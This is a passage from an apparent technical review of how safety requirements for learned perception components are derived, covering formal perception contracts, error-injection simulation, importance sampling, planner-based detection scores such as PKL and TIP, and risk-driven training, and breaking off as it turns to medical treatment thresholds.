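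They tested this in a driving simulator, where a car had to follow another vehicle and stay in its lane. The tests covered three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. All 54 combinations were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with real networks. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and these drives took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

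The other 12 failed because the method learns from data which situations could have produced an estimate, and on test data these included the true situation only 91.2% of the time. When the true situation is missing, the controller prepares for the wrong danger and the proof no longer applies. The steering method also made a large difference. On the same tracks and in the same weather, the correction rescued all 15 unsafe combinations with one steering method but only six with another.

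*VISION-SLS* (2026) goes further and designs the controller around the network's errors. It plans the route and the controller together, using a learned bound on the error in each state, so it can choose a route where the error is small. On a driving task for small race cars, it was safe in 100% of runs, compared with 93% reported for an earlier method. The guarantee again holds only if the learned bound is at least as large as the real error.

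Contracts that limit each estimate separately can miss problems that develop over time. In the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian, but the software kept changing its classification and could not predict her path. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) develops a formal language for requirements that span several images. For example, a new object must get a class within one second and then keep it. The paper does not derive the one-second limit from a level of harm, but a stopping-distance calculation can show how much distance the delay adds. If the braking car waits one second for a stable class, it travels another 15 metres, so it has to detect the obstacle at least 41.25 metres away.

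### When the vehicle does not follow the model

Even a network that always satisfies its contract cannot guarantee safety if the vehicle behaves differently from the model used in the proof. Hsieh and colleagues assume that the car moves at a constant speed and its wheels never slip. On ice, a car could leave its lane even if every estimate was in the permitted set.

Guarantees that replace the camera with a model of the motion are especially vulnerable to errors in that model. In addition to the sets in the table, Păsăreanu and colleagues derive a monitor that receives only TaxiNet's estimates and stops the system before an unsafe command. It doesn't need to be given the true position because the model has a fixed starting point and no randomness, so the commands given so far determine where the aircraft is. In practice, wind and uneven tyres would make the real position drift away from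 the calculated one, and the monitor could approve an unsafe command. The monitor also limits how long the system can operate. In their calculations, the probability that it has stopped the system approaches 100% as the journey gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

Engineers can make such proofs more robust by covering a range of vehicle behaviour. If the braking car must tolerate an overestimate of 3.75 metres whether it brakes at 5 or 6 metres per second squared, it has to react when the perceived distance is 33.75 metres instead of 30. Hsieh and colleagues note that their method can handle uncertain motion similarly. Each uncertainty the engineers include makes the proof apply to more real situations, but leaves less room for the network's errors or forces the vehicle to drive more cautiously.

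## Simulation: injecting errors and finding the safe range

A proof needs equations for how the controller and the vehicle behave. Commercial driving software is usually too complicated to describe that way, but engineers can run it in a simulator and see what happens when they feed it wrong information. This is called error injection. The simulated car keeps driving after each mistake, so the results include errors it recovers from. However, engineers get an estimated failure rate instead of a guarantee.

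### The experiment

Engineers replace the learned component with an error model, a small program that reads the true position of every object from the simulator and adds errors to it. The rest of the system runs as usual. They then take four steps:

1. Choose settings for the error model, such as a miss rate of 5% and a typical position error of 1 metre.
2. Simulate many episodes with those settings, drawing new random errors each time, and count the failures.
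3. Repeat this for other settings.
4. Keep the settings whose failure rate is below the limit.

safe range = all settings for which P(failure | setting) < limit

The braking car from the previous section can overestimate the distance by up to 3.75 metres without crashing. Suppose the error is constant during each approach but varies between approaches, following a normal distribution with an average of zero. The car then crashes in 11% of approaches if the standard deviation is 3 metres, and in 3% if it is 2 metres. To keep crashes to at most 1% of approaches, the standard deviation can be no more than 1.6 metres. Engineers can work this out from a table of the normal distribution, but in a closed loop there is rarely a formula for the result, so they have to run simulations and count the failures.

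### A pendulum with 441 settings

*Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) begins with a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. A camera-based component estimates the pendulum's angle and how fast it is turning. The errors in the two estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero, so their standard deviations describe the component completely. An episode fails if the pendulum ever tilts 45 degrees or more, and at most 10% of episodes may fail.

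Katz and colleagues test 21 values of each standard deviation, which makes a grid of 441 settings. They simulate 4.41 million episodes in total. With 10,000 episodes at each setting, a measured failure rate near 10% has a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points. The result is a safe region of the grid, and designers can look for the cheapest component that falls inside it.

Most settings need far fewer than 10,000 episodes. Katz and colleagues accept a setting once there is a 95% probability that its failure rate is below the limit. They start by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After 28 episodes without a failure, the probability that the rate is below 10% is:

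1 − 0.9²⁹ = 95.3%

(The exponent is 29 because the starting assumption has the same effect as one extra success.) An algorithm picks the setting for each new episode, favouring settings that are probably safe or that it has hardly tried. It stops testing a setting after accepting it.

Sharing results between neighbouring settings reduces the number of episodes needed even further. A pendulum with slightly larger errors should fail about as often, so Katz and colleagues count an episode at one setting as a fraction of an episode at nearby settings, and the fraction shrinks with distance. Suppose 10 episodes have run at one setting and 15 at each of two neighbours, all without a failure, and each neighbouring episode counts as 0.6. The total is 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 28, which is enough to accept the setting.

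With this method, the algorithm found most of the safe settings after 500 episodes, about one per setting, whereas the full experiment took 8,800 times as many. After 2,000 episodes, the algorithm had also accepted two unsafe settings. Sharing is riskiest at the edge of the safe range, where the failure rate can change quickly from one setting to the next. Katz and colleagues therefore let the algorithm learn from the results how widely to share at each setting. In their tests, at least 95% of the settings this version accepted were safe. Developers should still keep some distance from the edge, where wrongly accepted settings are likely to be.

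### Avoiding other aircraft

The second application is a camera system that looks for other aircraft so that a controller can avoid them. Katz and colleagues describe the detector by a straight line that falls with the distance r to the other aircraft:

P(detection) = y₀ × (1 − r ÷ x₀), for r between 200 and 1,000 metres

Outside these distances, the model detects nothing. The grid covers three quantities:

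| Quantity | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Distance at which the line would reach zero (x₀) | 21, from 1,000 to 3,000 metres |
| Height of the line at zero distance (y₀) | 21, from 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Horizontal field of view | 8, from 30 to 100 degrees |

If y₀ is 1, the probability of detecting an aircraft 600 metres away is 40% at the lowest value of x₀ and 80% at the highest. To represent a real network, Katz and colleagues choose a line that never rises above the network's measured detection rate. In a check on 200 encounters, these pessimistic lines led to more near collisions than the networks themselves, as intended.

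The full grid has 3,528 combinations. Katz and colleagues simulated 10,000 encounters for each, about 35 million in all, using an encounter model that Corso and colleagues published in 2022. A combination counts as safe if fewer than 30% of encounters end in a near mid-air collision.

The 30% limit only demonstrates the method, and no regulator would accept it. A realistic limit would depend on a target per flight hour and on exposure, as in the stopped-car calculation. Suppose the target is one near collision per million flight hours, and an aircraft has one encounter per thousand hours. The limit would then be a near collision in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters, which is 300 times stricter than 30%. Perhaps none of the 3,528 combinations would meet it.

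Stricter limits also require more simulation. Under the acceptance rule, eight encounters without a near collision are enough for a limit of 30%. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000, and 1 in a million requires about 3 million. Sharing results between neighbours reduces these numbers, but Katz and colleagues demonstrated the reduction only for common failures.

### Safe ranges for cars

Singh and colleagues propose a similar search for cars, but over sequences of errors instead of average rates. Their "safe contour" encloses every sequence of errors for which the car keeps a minimum distance from everything else. This captures timing, since a short error and a long one are different sequences. But a 10-second scenario with ten steps a second and two position errors per step takes 200 numbers to describe, and trying just ten values of each would take 10²⁰⁰ simulations.

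They therefore suggest several shortcuts. Engineers can leave out objects too far away to hit and errors the car would easily detect, such as another vehicle in the sky. They can also use a fast simulator that passes object positions straight to the driving software without drawing images. The last step turns the contour into simpler requirements. One sets the largest permitted error in the car's own position, lengthwise and sideways. Another sets the distances ahead, behind and to the side within which the car must recognize every object. Singh and colleagues outline the method but do not calculate any of these values.

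Philipp, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation-Based Elicitation of Accuracy Requirements for the Environmental Perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, carried out such a search for a prototype planner that had driven on the streets of Hamburg. In one urban scenario, they varied how well the car tracked and located an oncoming vehicle, and found measurable limits on tracking and position errors within which the planner stayed safe. They consider the method useful for a first set of requirements.

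A later thesis, *Between environmental perception and decision-making* (Philipp, 2024), derived requirements in several scenarios and then evaluated an object detector against them. Such a comparison should allow for uncertainty in the detector's test results. *CODEI* (2025), a method for choosing a robot's sensors and software together, does this by using the upper end of the confidence interval for each miss rate and false-alarm rate.

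*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) objects that simulation with error models mainly assesses a finished driving system and gives engineers little insight into how to design one. The objection is fair when the simulation produces only a crash rate. A safe range is more useful for design because it shows which errors the system tolerates, although engineers have to recalculate it whenever the system changes.

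### Learning the errors from a real detector

Katz and colleagues chose a normal distribution for the pendulum's errors. Engineers can instead fit the error model to a real component, which makes it a perception error model. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) did this for the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system. They ran the software on 1,000 20-second recordings of real traffic and compared its output with the labelled positions of the objects.

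They divide the area around the car into 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings, and distinguish four levels of visibility. For each combination, they estimate how likely the software is to keep detecting an object it has just detected, how likely it is to find one it has just missed, and how far off its positions are. They made three such models, one for each set of sensors, and simulated 500 drives with each in three situations. The table gives the share of drives in which the car came within 1 metre of the pedestrian or vehicle:

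| Situation | Camera only | Laser scanner only | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slow vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the pedestrian test, the camera-only model detected the person about as often as the other two models. But it got the person's position so wrong that the driving software did not predict a collision. All three models could have met a requirement on recall alone.

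The camera-only car did better with a slow vehicle and a pedestrian than with a pedestrian alone, because it drove more slowly. A requirement derived only from the combined test would therefore be too lenient for a pedestrian on an empty road. Zero failures in 500 drives is also still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.6%.

### Errors that last

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, give an example that shows how much timing matters. A detector processes 20 images a second and finds an obstacle in 99% of them. The car crashes if the detector misses the obstacle for a whole second. If the misses are independent, the probability of 20 in a row is:

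0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

Now suppose that the detector still misses 1% of images on average, but once it has missed an obstacle, it has an 80% chance of missing it again in the next image. The probability becomes:

0.01 × 0.8¹⁹ = 1.4 in 10,000

As with the No Entry signs, recall alone does not determine the result. The error model therefore needs a setting for how long misses last, and the requirement has to limit that duration.

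Piazzoni and colleagues' model has such a setting, because the chance of a miss depends on whether the software missed the object a moment earlier. But it treats all objects with the same position and visibility alike. If the real software never recognizes people in unusual clothing, the model spreads those misses over all pedestrians, and the simulated software eventually detects every one of them.

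The cause of an error matters for a similar reason. Innes and Ramamoorthy note that their model leaves out weather, time of day and reflections from the road. A simulation with such a model would use the same miss rate on wet and dry roads, so it would not show that rain can make misses both more likely and more dangerous.

An error model is valid if the car behaves the same way with the model as with the real component. Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (*A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, 2021) could check this directly because their detectors also ran on simulated laser scans. The car behaved similarly with both, and the error model cut computing time by a factor of 20. Piazzoni and colleagues write that properly checking a model fitted to real recordings would require physical driving tests. It is easier to check that the simulated errors have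 the same size and distribution as the real ones.

### Six kinds of error at an intersection

The error models of Piazzoni and colleagues, Innes and Ramamoorthy, and Sadeghi and colleagues are also limited because they add errors only to objects that exist, so they never produce a false alarm. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) include false alarms among the six kinds of error in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their simulated car has to cross a one-way street without traffic lights, where five vehicles have the right of way. They ran 18,356 simulations, about half with injected errors.

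Five kinds of error significantly raised the odds of a collision at this intersection: missed vehicles, blind regions, positions rotated by a fixed angle, delays of 0.29 or 0.58 seconds, and false alarms. The motorway studies left out false alarms, and doing the same here would have missed one of these risks.

The sixth kind of error multiplied the distance of every crossing vehicle by the same random factor, between zero and two. It brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions, possibly because a shared factor keeps the vehicles in the right order of distance. However, the braking car crashes if it overestimates a distance of 26 metres by 4 metres, so this result does not show that a detector can safely double distances.

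Nascimento and colleagues also vary how long errors last. With "intermittent" errors, the simulator injects an error with a set probability at every step, about 70 times a second. With "permanent" errors, it applies the probability once per run, and any error lasts the whole run. If the probability is 10%, permanent errors hide a vehicle throughout one run in ten, while intermittent errors would almost never hide it for as long as half a second at a time.

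### Simulating rare crashes

Counting failures becomes impractical when they are rare. As Innes and Ramamoorthy calculate, it takes 10 billion simulations to estimate a probability of 1 in a million to within about 1%. Importance sampling reduces this number by making errors more common in the simulation and then correcting for it:

estimated P(crash) = average over all runs of (1 if the run crashes, otherwise 0) × (real probability of the run ÷ its probability in the simulation)

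For example, suppose a crash takes three misses in a row and the real miss rate is 1%, so the crash probability is 1 in a million. If engineers raise the miss rate to 50% in simulation, one run in eight crashes. They then weight each crash by (0.01 ÷ 0.5)³, or 8 in a million. An eighth of that is 1 in a million, which matches the real crash probability.

Innes and Ramamoorthy apply this to a car that follows another at 70 km/h and has to brake when the other stops. They fitted the error model to a detector trained on real street images. Their algorithm learns at which distances to raise the miss rate:

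| Miss rate in the simulation | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the error model | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% at every distance | 1,000 | 748 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned for each distance | 100, after 1,000 for learning | 52 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The flat 50% rate produced the most crashes, but its estimate is about 10²⁹ times lower than the learned rate's. Most of its crashes include many misses at distances where a miss does no harm, which makes them extremely improbable in reality. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) notes that the estimate can also be wrong if the altered simulation never reaches one of the ways the system can fail. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guaranteed accuracy for a limited number of runs.

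Such a guarantee covers the sampling but not the error model. Innes and Ramamoorthy draw each detection independently given the situation, so their crash probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is valid only if misses are otherwise unrelated. If there were one car in a million that the real detector never recognized, the crash probability would be about 200 million times higher. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends giving special attention to complete failures, such as missing an object altogether, when modelling errors. These failures usually have the worst consequences, and estimating how often they happen in a reliable component takes a great deal of data.

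### The same errors with another planner

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In their scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while the simulator adds random errors to its perceived position. The standard deviation of the errors grows with distance:

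lengthwise: 1 metre + 2% of the distance

sideways: 0.2 metres + 0.625% of the distance

The commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs, while the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following traffic, collided in 40.1% of runs with the same kind of errors. According to *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025), industry uses such models widely. As with the driving models that Yu and colleagues compared, a requirement derived for one planner does not apply to another. Most of the simple planner's collisions must have been gentle, since the average squared speed difference was only 0.72 (about 3 km/h, if the speeds are in metres per second). If the limit covered only severe collisions, the two planners might differ much less.

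Even 2,000 runs without a collision do not show that the truck is safe, because the true rate could still be as high as 1 collision in about 670 cut-ins. Warner and colleagues therefore used two algorithms that search for errors leading to a crash. One caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, mostly with very improbable errors. The other searched for more likely errors and caused nine collisions in 300 runs. Neither result estimates the probability of a crash, because the algorithms search for errors that cause crashes.

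The collisions still help engineers decide what to improve. In five of the nine, the truck could have avoided the crash by braking within its physical limits, so a better planner might have prevented it. In the other four, the truck could no longer recover. Further analysis of collisions found by the first algorithm indicated that lengthwise errors matter more than sideways ones in this scenario, so developers could set a stricter limit on lengthwise errors.

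Warner and colleagues treat their formula for the errors as a requirement. They argue that any sensor whose errors are no larger should make the truck at least as safe as it was in the simulation. This argument works only if the real errors are as short-lived as the simulated ones. At 50 metres, the formula gives a lengthwise standard deviation of 2 metres, so a sensor that always places vehicles 2 metres too far away at that distance has an error of ordinary size in every measurement. A planner can average out the simulated errors over successive measurements, because the simulator draws a new error at each step, but it cannot average out a constant error.

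## Scores that weigh errors by their consequences

Simulating the closed loop shows which errors matter, but it is slow. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) needed three days to test one detector in simulated traffic, but only about four minutes to compute its scores from logged data. Several researchers have therefore kept the fixed test set and changed the scoring to weight each error by its effect on what the car does.

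### Comparing two plans

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) introduced the best-known score of this kind, Planning KL-Divergence (PKL). A planner works out where the car should go, once from the true objects and once from the detected ones, and PKL measures how much the two plans differ. If the detector is perfect, the plans are identical and PKL is zero.

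The planner is a neural network trained on 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes, a public dataset of street scenes from Boston and Singapore. Its input is a map and the objects of the past two seconds. For every quarter of a second over the next four seconds, it gives the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square around it. The difference between the plans at one moment is:

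D = sum over all squares of P(square | true objects) × ln [P(square | true objects) ÷ P(square | detected objects)]

PKL adds up D over all the moments.

Suppose there are only two squares, one that the car reaches if it brakes and one that it reaches if it drives on. A pedestrian is ahead, so the planner gives braking a probability of 90%. If the detector misses the pedestrian, this falls to 10%:

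D = 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 1.76

If the detector instead misses a distant parked car, and the probability of braking falls only to 88%, D is 0.002. Both misses lower recall by the same amount, but the missed pedestrian counts nearly 900 times as much in PKL.

Philion and colleagues compared PKL with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed. When they removed vehicles from real scenes, the PKL score got worse if the missing vehicles were close or fast, while NDS hardly changed. They then showed people two versions of the same scene with different artificial errors and asked which was more dangerous. In all 75 scenes, PKL and NDS ranked the two versions in opposite order. The PKL ranking matched 79% of the 730 responses.

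This is evidence that PKL is closer than NDS to people's idea of danger. It does not mean that PKL agrees with people 79% of the time in general, because the scenes were chosen for disagreement between the two metrics. Some comments also suggested that participants had misunderstood the task, and Philion and colleagues had to adapt NDS, which normally covers a whole dataset, to two-second clips.

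### The nuScenes entries in a new order

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) compares PKL with mAP for every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. The two scores ranked the entries in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but the correlation was only 0.47 among entries with an mAP above 0.45. Developers can therefore tell a good detector from a bad one with either score, but their choice among the best detectors may depend on which score they use.

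PKL also depends heavily on the scene. For the most accurate of three detectors that Guo and colleagues examined closely, mAP fell from 0.65 overall to 0.39 at night, but median PKL improved from 0.65 to 0.25 (lower is better), possibly because streets are emptier at night, which makes planning easier. A better average is reasonable, since emptier streets reduce exposure. But PKL combines exposure and error rate in one number, so a good value at night does not show that the detector would find the rare pedestrian who steps into the road.

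### A small change of plan can be worse than a large one

PKL measures how much a plan changes, whatever the result of the change. In the two-square example, a detector that reports a pedestrian who isn't there raises the probability of braking from 10% to 90%. D is again 1.76, so a needless stop counts as much as failing to brake for a person.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that the size of a change in behaviour is a poor measure of its consequences. In one of their examples, a falsely detected traffic cone sends the car on a wide detour. In another, an error makes the car swerve only slightly, but the car hits a cone.

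Their alternative, called TIP after the paper's title, requires a planner that assigns each action a utility, a number for how good its outcome would be. It measures how far an error shifts the comparison between the best action a* and some other action a:

shift = [U(a*) − U(a)] with detected objects − [U(a*) − U(a)] with true objects

TIP is the most negative shift over all the alternatives.

For example, hitting a pedestrian might have a utility of −1,000, a hard stop −5, and driving on a clear road 0. With a pedestrian ahead, stopping is better than driving on by 995. If the detector misses the pedestrian, stopping seems worse by 5, so the shift is −5 − 995 = −1,000. That seems right for such a serious error. But if the detector reports a pedestrian on a clear road, driving on seems worse by 995 when it is actually better by 5. The shift is −995 − 5, which is also −1,000, though the only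 harm is a needless stop. So TIP has the same problem as PKL in this simple case.

A direct measure of harm would be the utility the car actually loses, which is 995 for the miss and 5 for the false alarm. Its drawback is that it ignores errors that almost change the decision, whereas TIP includes them.

TIP's main advantage is in timing. In one test, a car travelling at 14 metres a second needs about 30 metres to stop, and the detector misses a stationary obstacle at various distances. The PKL score gets worse as the missed obstacle gets closer. The TIP score is worst at 30 metres, because at 20 or 25 metres the car would crash even if it detected the obstacle. TIP's ordering makes sense if all crashes are equally bad, but braking for an obstacle 20 metres away would still reduce the impact speed from about 50 to 32 km/h.

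Li and Yang also asked ten drivers to judge 258 pairs of scenes on which the scores disagreed. The drivers sided with TIP over PKL by 61% to 39%, and over NDS by 82% to 18%.

### Weighting errors without a planner

Some scores rely on geometry alone. Liao and colleagues use one that checks whether the detected box covers the object as seen from the car, and whether it puts the object's nearest points too far away. The distance part is the true distance divided by the detected distance, capped at 1. An obstacle 20 metres away therefore scores 1 if the detector places it at 18 metres, and 0.91 if it places it at 22 metres. The cap suits the braking car, for which only overestimating the distance is dangerous.

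*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) compares the corners of boxes instead of their centres, because clearance depends on where an object's edges are. It also leaves out hidden objects, which makes the score easier to interpret but excludes a person about to step out from between parked cars.

*EPSM* gives an example in which a car approaching an intersection fails to detect a vehicle coming from the left. Over the 28 frames shown, the F-score (with β = 1) stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while the safety score for objects falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the two vehicles converge.

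### Which scores predict collisions

None of these examples shows that a car crashes less often when its detector has a better score. Schreier and colleagues tested this with 16 detectors, made by saving each of eight designs after 36 and 72 hours of training. They ran each detector in a simulated car on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic, keeping the rest of the car's software the same. The table gives the strength of the correlation between each score and the results. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

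| Score | Driving score | Number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average distance between the two plans | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Distance between the plans' end points | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The two planner-based scores predicted collisions worse than ordinary average precision, and Schreier and colleagues warn against relying on such scores alone. They did not test PKL or TIP. The scores they did test measure the distance between plans in metres and so have the weakness that Li and Yang describe.

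Average precision with more weight on nearby objects predicted collisions best, with a correlation of 0.955. The same weighting lowered the correlation with the driving score because it favours cautious cars that complete less of the route. Collisions are more relevant to a safety requirement than the driving score, so giving nearby objects more weight may achieve much of what planner-based scores are meant to do.

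The exact order of the scores is uncertain. With 16 detectors, a correlation of 0.770 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.44 to 0.92. Including half-trained detectors widens the range of quality, which tends to raise correlations, as the nuScenes entries showed. The researchers computed the scores from the same drives in which the collisions happened, so scores from a separate test set might predict collisions less well. In the comparison by Liao and colleagues, NDS had a correlation of 0.806 with the collision rate, between the correlations for mAP and their own score. Both studies found that ordinary scores help predict collisions and that simple geometric weights improve the prediction.

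Newer studies address a similar question for complete driving systems. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight systems on two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores a planned four-second path against recorded traffic, and Bench2Drive runs the system on 220 simulated routes where other vehicles react. The rank correlation with the Bench2Drive driving score was 0.90 for NAVSIM's overall score, 0.83 for its progress measure and only 0.45 for its collision measure. The plain distance between the planned and recorded paths had a correlation of −0.36 across seven systems, too weak to distinguish from zero.

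The correlation for collisions is probably low because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that measure, which left little variation, and because Bench2Drive penalizes slow driving as well as crashes. The system with the best collision measure came fifth in the driving score, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. Someone with a safety target would need to know the correlation with crashes alone.

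Other results are mixed. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions of a driving model and found that versions with better collision scores on recorded traffic tended to drive worse in simulation, perhaps because recorded vehicles cannot react. A new score in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) had a correlation of 0.69 with a simulated driving score, 0.08 higher than earlier scores. This is stronger than the weak correlations reported in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), but it leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

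### Training a detector on consequences

If developers can calculate what an error costs, they can also train the component to avoid the costly ones. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, add a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = ordinary error + λ × risk(state, error)

The risk is the expected future cost of making this error in this state, if later errors follow an assumed error model. Developers can make this estimate more cautious by averaging only the worst outcomes. The parameter λ sets the weight given to the risk.

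Suppose a motor-balanced pendulum leans 0.2 radians (11 degrees) to one side. Overestimating the lean by 0.2 radians still makes the motor push the right way, but underestimating it by the same amount makes the pendulum look upright, so the motor does nothing. The ordinary loss is the same for both errors. With the risk term, the pendulum stayed up for an average of 492 out of 500 steps, compared with 234 without it.

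The researchers also use the risk function to choose training images. They generate more images from states where an error makes the greatest difference:

weight of a state = highest risk of any error − risk with no error

For a camera system that looks for other aircraft, errors weigh most when there is just enough time to avoid a collision. If a collision is inevitable, detecting the aircraft changes nothing, so the weight is close to zero.

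Corso and colleagues trained three detectors with each method and tested them in 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which would end in a near collision if the aircraft took no action. The risk term in the loss alone reduced near collisions slightly, the choice of training images alone reduced them by 33%, and both together reduced them by 37%, so most of the combined reduction came from the images.

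Recall on evenly spread test images rose only from 0.38 to 0.39, and precision from 0.78 to 0.79. The detectors would score almost the same on a benchmark of such images, although one kind led to over a third fewer near collisions. This is some of the clearest evidence that a recall requirement must specify the situations it applies to.

The risk function depends on its error model, which treats each later miss as independent of earlier ones, given the aircraft's relative position. It therefore understates the danger of persistent misses, as do the earlier calculations that assume independence. Corso and colleagues state that their method gives no safety guarantee.

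Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, let a detector guide a simulated car and trained the detector on the car's violations of four rules: avoid collisions, keep its distance, do not brake needlessly and keep moving. Compared with training for detection accuracy, this lowered the total violation score from 105.6 to 76.5 in clear weather, and from 479 to 129 in fog, which was not part of the detector's training.

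The total adds squared speeds to metres and other quantities, so it depends on the units. With speeds in km/h, collisions would count about 13 times as much. But the collision part alone also fell, from 42.8 to 25.1 in clear weather and from 304 to 47 in fog. In clear weather, accuracy rose from 54% to 84% for vehicles ahead in the same lane and fell from 66% to 58% for other objects. This trade-off makes sense only if the rules cover every object that matters. A vehicle in the next lane that is about to cut in would count as unimportant until it entered the lane.

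Weighting errors by their consequences during training has also worked for predicting where pedestrians will walk. In *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022) weighted each pedestrian by how much a wrong prediction would change the car's controls. Collisions fell from 11 to 1 in 100 simulated drives, although the average prediction error grew from 2.09 to 2.14 metres. The car also drove 5% more slowly, which may explain some of the drop in collisions. Liao and colleagues gave more weight to the near side of each object when training a model that learns detection and planning together, which cut its collision rate by nearly 30%.

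### Flaws in the planner

A planner-based score can be no better than its planner. If the planner ignored cyclists, a detector could miss every cyclist and still get a perfect PKL. The most likely car position predicted by PKL's planner is wrong by 1.27 metres on average, and Guo and colleagues note that the planner may lack information about which way the car is supposed to turn at an intersection. They also found that when the car was surrounded by false vehicles 3 metres away, PKL improved from 217 to 179 as the number of false vehicles rose from 10 to 30.

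Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, add that PKL measures distance from a reference plan, not safety. They kept every detection that would be dangerous if real, even those with low confidence scores. In one scene, this kept a bus that the usual threshold would have discarded, and the resulting plan looked safer. Yet the mean PKL over ten driving sequences worsened from 79.0 to 81.4 at best, because the extra false alarms also changed plans. A developer who chose between the two methods by mean PKL would therefore return to the usual threshold, which discards the bus.

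Li and Yang reply that a score's dependence on the planner is not necessarily a drawback. They say developers should verify the planner first and compare only scores that come from the same one. This is convincing for a company that tests a detector for its own car. The errors a car can tolerate depend on its planner, as the two truck planners in the previous section showed, so a score that ignored the planner would miss something important.

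Developers then have to recalculate when the planner changes, but they can keep the same method. Pham Cong and colleagues use a planner to find the parts of a camera image where detection matters. When they switched to a planner based on collision warnings and recalculated those parts, their method did about as well as searching the whole image but used 3.6 to 5.1 times fewer pixels.

The reply is less convincing for a public benchmark, whose planner may not resemble the one in any competitor's car. Even within one company, the score takes the plan made from the true objects as correct, so developers need a separate test of whether that plan is safe.

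### From a ranking to a limit

A PKL of 0.65 does not correspond to any number of crashes per hour, and neither does a TIP score. One way to get closer to a limit is to score errors in physical units. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score a false alarm by the speed the car would lose, and a miss by how hard the car would have to brake. For a stationary obstacle, the required braking is:

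braking = speed² ÷ [2 × (distance − speed × reaction time)]

A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 4.4 metres per second squared to stop before a missed obstacle 30 metres away, and at 7.3 if the obstacle is 20 metres away. A limit on the required braking therefore sets the distance at which the detector must find an obstacle, as the stopping distance did for the braking car. This calculation needs no planner. On two public datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error.

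Recordings can make a miss look less serious than it is. In one example, a detector misses a vehicle ahead for 16 seconds, yet the required braking never exceeds 2.4 metres per second squared because the recorded car slowed down and stopped during that time. A car that relied on this detector might not have slowed down at all. Kaul and colleagues say that their scores cannot replace closed-loop tests.

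A score would have a natural pass mark if it weighted each error by the probability that the error causes a crash. Imagine that a detector makes 2,000 misses in 100 hours. For 1,990 of them, the probability of a crash is 1 in 10 million, and for the other ten it is 1 in 10,000:

(1,990 × 0.0000001 + 10 × 0.0001) ÷ 100 hours = 1.2 crashes per 100,000 hours

If the target is one crash per million hours, this detector's risk is 12 times too high, and ten of its misses account for more than four-fifths of that risk. The risk function of Corso and colleagues could supply such probabilities if a crash were scored as 1 and every other outcome as 0. Engineers would still need to check the sum with closed-loop simulation, because the sum treats each miss separately, even when the detector misses the same pedestrian many times in a row.

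## Medicine: from the harm of a wrong result to a minimum sensitivity

A detector's total crash risk can be judged acceptable or not only if someone has set a target for crashes. Doctors seldom have such a target. They can instead weigh the benefit of a correct result to a patient against the harm of a wrong one, and require a test to leave patients better off than they would be without it. Medical researchers worked out this condition long before clinics used machine learning, and it applies equally to blood tests and neural networks.

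### The treatment threshold

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not be ill. Treatment brings a benefit B if the patient has the disease and a harm H if not. With a probability of disease p, treatment is worthwhile if:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

The two sides are equal at the treatment threshold:

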